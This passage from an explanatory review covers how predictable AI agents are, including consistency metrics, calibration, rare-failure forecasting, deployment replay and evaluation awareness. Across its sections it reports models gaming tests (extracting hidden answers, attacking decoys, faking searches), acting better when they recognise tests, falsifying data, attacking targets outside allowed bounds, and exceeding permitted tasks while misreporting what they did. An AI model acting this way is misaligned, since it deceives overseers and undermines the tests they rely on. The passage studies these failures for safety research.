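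Another objection was that the result is obvious, because harder tasks cause more mistakes and there is no reason for them to cause more pursuit of wrong goals. But more mistakes do not automatically raise error-incoherence. On a single pass-or-fail test, a lower success rate *lowers* it, so a rise on long software repairs has to come from how the failures are spread across tests and runs.

The most serious objection is that the study treats a lack of ability as if it were a wrong intention. The smaller models in the bowl experiment missed the bottom because they were bad at copying the steps, not because they were aiming for somewhere else. Their large bias is therefore weak evidence about whether a capable system would have the wrong goal. Similarly, a model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle is biased, but its error is about a historical fact rather than a goal.

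Critics also raised the case of a model that hides its aims during testing. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would count as biased, since it would consistently produce a result its designers did not want. This is true once the model acts on its aims, but if it behaves well during the tests, those aims do not show up in the measurement. Hägele and colleagues accept that their method needs well-defined correct answers and so cannot measure hidden objectives with confidence.

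One commenter argued that the measure combines three kinds of failure with different remedies. Suppose a user tells a coding agent at the start of a long job not to touch the customer records, and it later deletes some. The instruction may have lost its influence after hours of other work. The agent may never have checked whether the files it deleted were customer records. Or it may have considered both the instruction and the files' contents and deleted them anyway. The commenter suggested repeating the instruction just before the risky step and giving the agent an easy way to ask for more information. Any failures that remained after both changes would suggest a fault in how the agent weighs its instructions. The commenter expected forgotten instructions to explain most failures on long tasks, but did not test this.

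Sohl-Dickstein and his co-authors revised their work in response, and he apologised for their online summary, parts of which he called sloppy. One author also conceded that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, because readers may take it to mean making few errors, or making related errors within one run. The revised summary uses "error incoherence" and describes its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent, which fits the evidence better. One critic noted that in the study's results for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, error incoherence fell as model size increased on four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein and his co-authors still regard the increase in error incoherence with longer work as their most robust finding.

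### Consistency in agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure variation between runs without dividing it by the error. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about 24 months from early 2024. They used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 problems that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent deals with simulated airline customers who want refunds or booking changes. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

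Each agent attempted each task five times. Rabanser and colleagues turned off the random choice of words where possible, but results still varied. How busy a server is can affect the order of its calculations, which slightly changes how numbers are rounded. A tiny rounding difference can change a word and then everything after it.

Their score for outcome consistency is

$$C = \text{average of } (2p - 1)^2 \text{ over all tasks}$$

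where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent completed a task. An airline agent that approves the same valid refund in three runs out of five has a *p* of 0.6 and a score of only 0.04. Approving it four times out of five gives 0.36, and five times out of five gives 1. Refusing it five times out of five also gives 1, because the score measures repeatability and not success.

Since (2*p* − 1)² equals 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), the score falls linearly as the variance rises. The agent that passes each test 90% of the time has a consistency of 0.64, compared with 0 for the agent that passes half the time and 1 for the agent that always passes one test and always fails the other. The two measures therefore rank the agents differently, and consistency is the better guide to how hard a known task's result is to forecast. With only five runs, the score tends to be slightly too high. An agent that succeeds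 by chance half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0, because its pass rate over five runs differs from its true pass rate.

### Confidence that identifies failures

An agent that sometimes fails is easier to use if it can tell people when to check its work. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent, after it had finished a task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. They measured calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches the actual success rate. They also measured discrimination, which is how often the agent gives the success a higher confidence than the failure, across all pairs of one success and one failure.

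Suppose two agents each complete seven tasks out of ten. The first reports 70% confidence on every task, so it is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its confidence scores to find the three failures. The second reports 95% on each success and 90% on each failure. It is badly overconfident about the failures, but its discrimination is perfect, so a user who had learned to check everything below 95% would catch all three.

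The results for successive generations of models were mixed:

| What Rabanser and colleagues measured | Change in newer models |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Improved noticeably, especially in Claude models |
| Obeying the rules of the airline task | Improved, with far fewer violations in the newest models |
| Outcome consistency | Still low in all models, with little improvement |
| Discrimination on τ-bench | Generally improved |
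| Discrimination on GAIA | No clear improvement, and worse in some of the newest models |

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more in their approach because they can solve a problem in more ways. Agents tended to use the same types of action on each run but in a different order. The way consistency is calculated may also explain part of the result, since a small model that fails a hard task every time scores 1 on that task, while a larger model that completes it in three runs out of five scores 0.04. The ten-hour jobs described earlier show the same effect.

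Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that always succeeds would be perfectly consistent. But they point out that agents are far from this, and that researchers keep introducing harder tests as soon as models master the old ones. Users also hand over harder work as models improve.

The study covers only two kinds of task, with one set of supporting software for each, and 26 airline tasks is a small sample. A language model judged whether agents broke the rules, and it may have made mistakes. Errors in tests can also make agents look less reliable than they are. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration was much better on the 26 sound tasks than on the full airline test, because a confident, correct agent looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

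### Small changes to the task

In real use, people rarely give an agent exactly the same task twice. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording the instructions could affect whether an agent succeeded, and that models varied widely in how well they handled rewording. The newest models generally showed modest improvements.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score over ten closely related versions of each instruction. On instructions about the number of words to write, OpenAI's GPT-5 had an ordinary accuracy of 96% and a stricter score of 88%, while Qwen3-32B had 83% and 40%. The stronger model was much less sensitive to small changes in the instructions. If the stricter score requires success on all ten versions, independent failures would have produced scores of about 66% and 16%. Both models did better,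 which suggests that their failures cluster on particular instructions and that someone who studied those instructions could predict some of the failures.

An agent's tools may also fail. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the online services that agents relied on return errors or respond slowly at random. They ran each task three times and measured the share of tasks an agent completed at least once and the share it completed all three times. When 60% of calls to the services had a fault, Claude Opus 4.6 completed about 77% of tasks at least once, only four points lower than without faults. The share it completed all three times fell from about 71% to 56.5%, so the gap between the two shares roughly doubled, from 9.9 to 20.5 points. This is still impressive, because at that fault rate an agent that made ten calls would have only about one chance in 10,000 of meeting no faults.

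Ye and colleagues conclude that faults harm an agent's consistency much more than the best it can do. But these two measures respond differently to any loss of ability. If an agent's success rate on a task fell from 90% to 80%, its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts would fall only from 99.9% to 99.2%, while its chance of succeeding all three times would fall from 73% to 51%. The results therefore show that agents become less dependable when tools fail, but not that their failures become random in some new way.

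Even without added faults, models with similar peak ability can differ considerably in how consistently they succeed. Across the general and conversational tasks, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each succeeded at least once in three attempts on about 82% to 83%. Opus 4.6 succeeded all three times on 70.4% of tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 57.8%.

### Whether failures occur where people expect them

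A failure can be consistent from run to run and still surprise people. A model might always add 50-digit numbers correctly but get 3,913 plus 92 wrong every time. Its designers could find the mistake by testing that sum, but few people would think to test it.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared several families of models on questions whose difficulty for people was known. Questions that people found easy were usually easy for the models too. But even when models were made larger and trained to follow instructions, there was no range of easy questions on which users could safely stop checking the answers. In a comment for Science Media Centre Spain, the researcher Andreas Kaltenbrunner explained that the larger models tended to give plausible wrong answers to questions they might otherwise have avoided.

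The models in that study are now old. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar mistakes by newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these are anecdotes, so we can't estimate an error rate from them. The improved calibration that Rabanser and colleagues found suggests that recent models are better at expressing doubt.

Later studies disagree about whether people and models find the same things hard. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares them on 160 problems that involve finding the best explanation for something. The correlation between people's accuracy and the models' was 0.67. People were right 48.7% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models failed, and 84.6% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models solved. How hard people find a problem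 is therefore a useful guide to where models fail, though it explains less than half of the variation in the models' accuracy between problems.

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) examines mistakes on visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. The models' mistakes followed patterns, including a human-like preference for rules that were too simple. Weaker models' mistakes were easier for a classifier to distinguish from people's than stronger models' mistakes were, so on these puzzles, at least, the stronger models made mistakes more like people's.

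More reasoning can instead weaken the link between what people find hard and what models get wrong. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compared what people found hard with the predicted difficulty for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. The correlation fell from about 0.65 to 0.45 as the model was allowed more reasoning. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which uses error rates from South Korea's national university entrance exam, also reports that extra reasoning changes which questions models get right. How closely the models' failures matched students' depended on the model family.

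However, failures that people don't expect may still be predictable. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* describes a simple program that reads GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity before the model starts to answer. At every reasoning setting, the program predicted failures better than a measure of how hard the problems are for humans did. Unlike most users, designers can look inside their own models this way.

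Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports that different families of models gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. Many of the errors involved scientific knowledge that was still changing, or updating a probability given new evidence. A doctor who knew this could check answers to these kinds of questions especially carefully. But asking a second model would give little protection, because it might make the same mistake.

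### How often, how randomly and how foreseeably models fail

An agent that fails less often can be either easier or harder to predict. Suppose an old agent always completes the same 70 jobs out of 100 and always fails the other 30, while its replacement completes each job with a probability of 90%. The number of failures falls from 30 to about 10, but for a forecaster who knew which jobs the old agent would fail, the average squared error rises from 0 to 0.09. If the old agent had instead completed each job with a probability of 70%, the forecaster's error would have fallen from 0.21 to 0.09. The low consistency that Rabanser and colleagues found suggests that real agents are somewhere between these two cases.

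The evidence that failures become more random is stronger for longer work than for larger models. Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that is random, rose with the length of reasoning or action in every setting they tried, while its relationship with model size depended on the task. The claim that more capable systems are harder to predict therefore has more support when it is about agents that work alone for longer, since they take more steps between human decisions. Even for these agents, the random share of error can rise while the total amount of random error falls.

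Better calibration lets a company estimate how many of its next thousand jobs will fail, but on open-ended tasks like those in GAIA, newer agents are not clearly better than older ones at indicating which jobs will fail.

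## Predicting deployed behaviour from tests

Before release, designers have to infer how a model will behave in use from how it behaves in tests. Suppose they run a coding agent on 10,000 practice jobs and it never deletes a file it should have kept. To conclude that it will rarely do so for customers, they have to assume that 10,000 jobs are enough to reveal a rare fault, that the practice jobs resemble customers' jobs, and that the agent acts the same way in tests as in use.

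### How much a clean test proves

Let *p* be the chance that the agent deletes a wrong file on any one job. If the jobs are independent, the chance of *n* clean jobs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

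$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system completes 10,000 test jobs without an unwanted deletion, the statistical rule of three lets its designers be 95% confident only that the deletion rate is below 0.03%. That would still allow up to about 3,000 unwanted deletions in 10 million uses.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
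| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But if the agent deletes a wrong file once in 100,000 jobs, it has about a 90% chance of completing 10,000 tests without doing so, and it will delete about 100 wrong files over 10 million uses.

The rule applies only if the tests are independent. Suppose an agent deletes files only in projects with an unusual folder structure. If the designers ran 100 different jobs 100 times each, the agent could pass all 10,000 runs because none of the 100 jobs had that structure.

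The rule of three also assumes that every failure is recognised. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) searched about 700,000 replies from an OpenAI model for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their search would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. After allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could rule out only those that occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. That is equivalent to 20 cases in the sample, whereas the rule of three would have given a bound of three.

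### Forecasting the worst of many requests

Designers can learn more from a clean test by measuring how close each request came to causing a failure. A model may refuse a harmful request in every test and still comply once in 10,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the request's elicitation probability, *p*. They convert it to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. The mathematics of extreme values suggests that the highest scores should follow a straight line:

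$$\psi(n) \approx \alpha + \beta \ln n$$

Here *ψ*(*n*) is the score that only one request in *n* exceeds, so it approximates the worst score among *n* requests. The forecaster estimates *α* and *β* from the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line. On this line, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies ln *p* by the same fraction. The table uses invented numbers in which that fraction is two thirds.

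| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

The designers in this example would probably have seen no failures in their test, but they could expect some users to find requests that work fairly often.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the probability for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they give designers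 false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

They also generated 100,000 sets of opening instructions for an assistant. They then forecast how likely the assistant would be, under the worst set, to choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as one that increased its own power. When no set in the test sample had raised the probability of that answer above 50%, the forecasts were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

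In these experiments, the simulated use was at most 1,000 times larger than the test, whereas companies handle billions of requests a day. The test requests also came from the same source as the later ones. Real attackers change their requests after seeing what the model refuses, and Jones and colleagues did not study how accurate the forecasts are when that happens.

### Replaying real conversations

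OpenAI has tried to make its tests resemble real use by replaying it. Williams and colleagues, who work there, describe the procedure:

1. Take a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have another model check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or lying about the use of a tool.
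4. After release, check real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts for releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, made using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate of a behaviour was 10 in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

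Replay correctly predicted whether the rate of a kind of forbidden content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in seven. The size of a change was harder to predict. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, hateful content rose from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000 replies, while the forecast was a rise to 25.1.

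The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

They also compared replay with the simplest forecast, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better on average. It was closer on eight of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only three of the nine whose rates had stayed about the same. Assuming no change is therefore a good forecast most of the time, but designers can never use it to predict a new problem.

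Williams and colleagues registered predictions for GPT-5.4 before its release. They later improved the simulation and registered new predictions before looking at the results. Neither set of predictions reliably beat the assumption of no change. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how tools behaved. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation but can't know in advance what users will ask.

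But these models followed one another within months, and people used them in similar ways. A much more capable model may attract new kinds of work that don't appear in old conversations, as happened when Claude Code's users moved towards more valuable tasks. Williams and colleagues warn against relying on their results after a sudden change in what models can do. They also found that a typical misbehaviour rate varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. This may be partly because OpenAI adjusted the models' instructions after release.

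Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried replaying chats from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the method was right about 64% of the time when picking which of two models would misbehave less.

### Simulating the work of agents

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their actions change files and services that later actions depend on. Running an unreleased agent on the real ones could cause the harm that the designers want to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model simulate the tools' responses. They then had another model try to identify the real run in a pair of one real and one simulated run. It wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time at first. Once the simulator had access to the original run, the project's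 code, past tool responses and read-only versions of online services, the error rate rose to 49.5%, which is about chance.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies this method to 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. A monitoring model looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged GPT-6 Astra 34 times and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 73 times. It gave neither model a flag at the highest level, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate as high as about one such action in 18,000 tasks. OpenAI cautions that its staff use its agents differently from customers. It published these figures on the day of release, before anyone could compare them with customers' experience.

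Tests that seem alike can also give very different results. In one of OpenAI's tests, agents worked on extremely hard cybersecurity problems and could cheat by attacking a nearby decoy. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoy in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran simulated cybersecurity exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the institute changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, this happened in only two of 500 runs. Designers who had run only the decoy test might have concluded that GPT-6 Astra stays within bounds, and repeating that test would not have revealed the mistake.

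### Models that recognise a test

Larger samples and realistic tasks don't help if a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test. Suppose it misbehaves on a share *p* of real tasks, recognises a share *r* of tests, and behaves perfectly in those. The designers will then measure

$$\text{rate in tests} = (1 - r)\,p$$

If a model never misbehaves in tests it recognises, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be half the true rate when it recognises half the tests, and 100 times too low when it recognises 99% of them. The rule of three does not correct for this, because its upper bound applies to the model's behaviour in tests, not in use.

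Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described an experimental training run in which it rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI has since reported that some of its models, starting with o3, reasoned more about grading and oversight over the course of training meant to improve their abilities. The increase appeared in ability tests and games as well as in alignment tests, so designers may cause it unintentionally.

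Most ordinary tests are easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of those in each group of traditional tests as tests, often because of simple clues such as exam-style questions. It also labelled about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests. These rates show what a model can recognise when asked, but it may not check for this unprompted. In traditional tests, GPT-5.2's unprompted reasoning mentioned an alignment test in up to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% in real use.

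Even replay was less convincing for GPT-6 Astra. Its reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original runs, which came from several models. In Apollo Research's own tests, GPT-6 Astra showed evaluation awareness in 50.6% of runs at the highest reasoning setting. In one exercise, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because the model so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days.

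Some evidence suggests that models' recognition of tests does not explain all of the improvement. When OpenAI kept only the coding tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the 53% for all tasks. This comparison works only if models write down their suspicions that they are being tested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less dependable for monitoring than its predecessor's.

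Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In the UK institute's exercises, GPT-6 Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it correctly believed that nothing was real, the 60 attacks are weak evidence of what it would do to real targets. The institute could not yet tell how much this belief affected the model's behaviour, and noted that other models had wrongly called real surroundings simulated before acting out of bounds.

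The claim that more capable systems are harder to predict gets more direct support from evaluation awareness than from most of the evidence about failure rates. A model that is better at noticing small inconsistencies in a test is harder to test, even if it is no more erratic than its predecessor. However, the comparison between replayed and traditional tests suggests that designers can recover some of the lost predictability by making tests more realistic.

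### One model, three measurements

Designers also have to decide what counts as a success, which can be unclear when a model cheats. The testing organisation METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. On one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

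| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

None of these treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the run as a failure may underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving out such runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It used the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not far ahead of others.

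METR also found the cheating partly reassuring. The misbehaviour was fairly obvious, and OpenAI had detected and reported similar incidents inside the company, which suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra, released about ten weeks later, did misbehave less in most of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI believes it improved the model's behaviour, but the model may have become better at recognising when to behave, and the test scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

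### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Tests sometimes reveal a problem before release. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back, and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name.

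This shows that designers can discover some of a capable model's faults before releasing it. Finding a fault is also stronger evidence than finding none. A few clear cases of an agent exceeding its permission prove that it can happen, while thousands of runs may be clean because the sample was too small, the tasks were unrealistic or the model recognised the test.

But the tests found the faults after OpenAI had trained GPT-6.1 Astra and planned its release, so the episode is evidence of timely detection, not of an ability to predict a model's dispositions from its training plan. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had become better at persisting with difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to choose between more persistence and less unauthorised behaviour. Designers could have foreseen that tension in general terms, but they needed tests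 to learn how it had turned out in this model. Because customers never used GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody can check how often it would have overstepped in deployment.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company had paused training of its most capable models after several security incidents, and had recently resumed it after cutting off the models' internet access. This limits what a model can reach during training even if its designers mispredict its behaviour.

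## How the number, length and authority of delegated tasks enter into risk

Cutting off a model's internet access limits the damage an unforeseen action can do, though it doesn't make the model easier to predict. The delegation claim is that the same mistakes can do more harm when people give a system more tasks, longer tasks or wider access.

### Who makes the claim, and on what evidence

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) made an early version of the claim in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They say a system has more agency if people give it a goal without saying how to reach it, it acts on the world with no human in between, it behaves as though it were pursuing a measurable objective, and it plans over long periods. Someone who compiles a literature review with a search engine chooses the queries and reads the papers, but with a more agentic system they supply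 only the topic and no longer decide which papers matter. A factory robot may run unattended for months, but Chan and colleagues don't count it as an agent because its actions affect only the product it is making.

Chan and colleagues expect much of the harm to come from decisions that people hand over gradually. Each organisation may have good reasons to delegate one more function, and none may consider the combined loss of control large enough to worry about. They support this with examples and earlier research, and call for ways to measure agency so that researchers can test whether more agency is associated with more harm.

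Mitchell and colleagues also use cases to support the stronger conclusion described earlier. One is a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This is a good argument for keeping a human check on a decision to go to war. But one near miss in a system with nothing like a modern agent can't show how risk changes as autonomy increases.

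Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, would limit agents' authority more selectively, based on a task's criticality (how severe the consequences of failure would be) and reversibility (how far anyone can undo the effects). They would give agents standing permission for routine work that is easy to undo, but in hospitals or critical infrastructure they would grant access only for the duration of a task. They do not test their proposed framework on accident data.

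One objection to the claim is that companies have always delegated work to people whose minds they can't inspect. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, replies that delegating to software is different because institutions have grown up around human delegation. An employee who approves a change can be questioned and punished, and usually admits to being unsure. When an agent approves a change, nobody is responsible unless the company has arranged for someone to be, and the agent sounds about equally confident whether or not it has good grounds. Dykstra grants that delegating to people has its own dangers, and he too argues from examples.

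None of these four works compares how often agents caused harm at different levels of delegation. The claim that delegation raises risk therefore depends on reasoning about how it could, and some of that reasoning is simple arithmetic.

### Number, chance and cost

Suppose a company delegates several types of task. For type *i*, let *n* be the number of tasks, *p* the chance that one fails and *c* the average cost of a failure. The expected harm is

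$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_i n_i\,p_i\,c_i$$

The table shows an invented month for an office agent.

| Task | Number | Chance of failure | Cost of a failure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting emails | 10,000 | 1% | $5 | $500 |
| Paying refunds | 1,000 | 0.5% | $200 | $1,000 |
| Changing the customer database | 10 | 0.2% | $500,000 | $10,000 |

The total expected loss is $11,500, and 87% of it comes from the ten database changes among the 11,010 tasks. The agent is less likely to get these wrong than any other task, but each one adds $1,000 to the expected loss, as much as all the refunds together.

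The variety of tasks is therefore a poor measure of risk. Adding 20 new kinds of drafting work would hardly change the company's total, while adding one more database change a month would raise it by 9%. Variety matters more if a new kind of task is unlike anything the designers tested, because then nobody knows *p*.

The figures in the cost column depend heavily on whether the damage can be reversed. If staff kept a backup and could repair a failed database change for $5,000, the expected loss from those changes would fall from $10,000 to $100, even if the agent failed just as often.

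The largest term in the sum is often the hardest to estimate. The company should expect about 100 bad emails a month, so it will soon have a good estimate of the email failure rate. By the rule of three, it would need about 1,500 database changes without a failure to be confident that the database failure rate is below 0.2%, which would take more than 12 years at ten changes a month. It also has a 79% chance of getting through its first year without a database failure. If it does, its losses would average about $1,500 a month that year, and its managers might conclude that delegation was nearly eight times safer than it is.

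### Why longer tasks fail more often

A company can hand over 100 hours of work as 100 short jobs or as one long one. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of the difference. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of a task, with the minutes measured by how long a skilled person would need. If *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

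$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

An agent's chance of completing a task halves each time the task's length increases by the agent's time horizon (the length at which it succeeds half the time), just as radioactivity halves with each half-life. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 50% chance of completing Tuesday's, it has a 25% chance of completing both.

Solving the equation for a success rate of 80% gives *t* = 0.322*h*, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. Requiring higher success rates shortens the horizon much further. The table shows the model's results for an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours.

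| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours 35 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 13 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 42 seconds |

The model worked fairly well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI system in Ord's data. Its 50% horizon of 59 minutes implied an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. The model did much worse for Claude Opus 4.5. On its original set of tasks, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27.

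Ord's model was also too optimistic for other AI systems, though the gap was unusually large for Opus 4.5. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that 50% horizons were typically four to six times as long as 80% horizons, whereas Ord's model implies a ratio of about three.

One possible reason is that some failures, such as misreading the instructions at the start, don't depend on task length. If 16% of tasks failed this way and the rest followed Ord's model, the 80% horizon would be 0.09 times the 50% horizon, the ratio METR measured for Opus 4.5. Other causes can produce the same ratio, so the match doesn't show that this one is responsible.

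Another possible reason is that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours.

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 92% | 58% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% |

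The average falls below 80% at about 40 minutes but doesn't reach 50% until about three hours, so the 80% horizon is only 0.22 times the 50% horizon. METR's data do contain large differences between tasks. An analysis cited in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) found that when a model attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent. Another analysis cited there found that allowing for such differences changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

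Chance may also have contributed to Opus 4.5's gap. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord was puzzled by the gap and noted that estimates for any single model are noisy.

### Whether agents become safer as they go on

In the same essay, Ord withdrew his assumption of a constant failure rate. A more flexible model, which let the rate fall as a task went on, fitted METR's data better. This suggests that an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the next, which would make long tasks less risky to delegate than a constant rate implies.

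But the table of hard and easy tasks shows why the data can't establish it. The average there declines more and more slowly, even though the agent's failure rate on each task never changes, because the agent has failed most of the long hard tasks and nearly all its remaining successes are on easy ones. Zhao proves that the usual curve of success against task length can't rule out a failure rate that *rises* during a task.

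Repeated attempts can help test whether the failure rate stays constant throughout a task. If it does, the chance of completing the task four times in a row equals the chance of completing a task four times as long once. This holds for any rate, so it also holds on average across hard and easy tasks, provided that long and short tasks have the same mix of the two. The horizon for four successes out of four should then be four times shorter than the horizon for success on one attempt. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that found it only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, which suggests that success on a given task falls more steeply with length than a constant rate allows.

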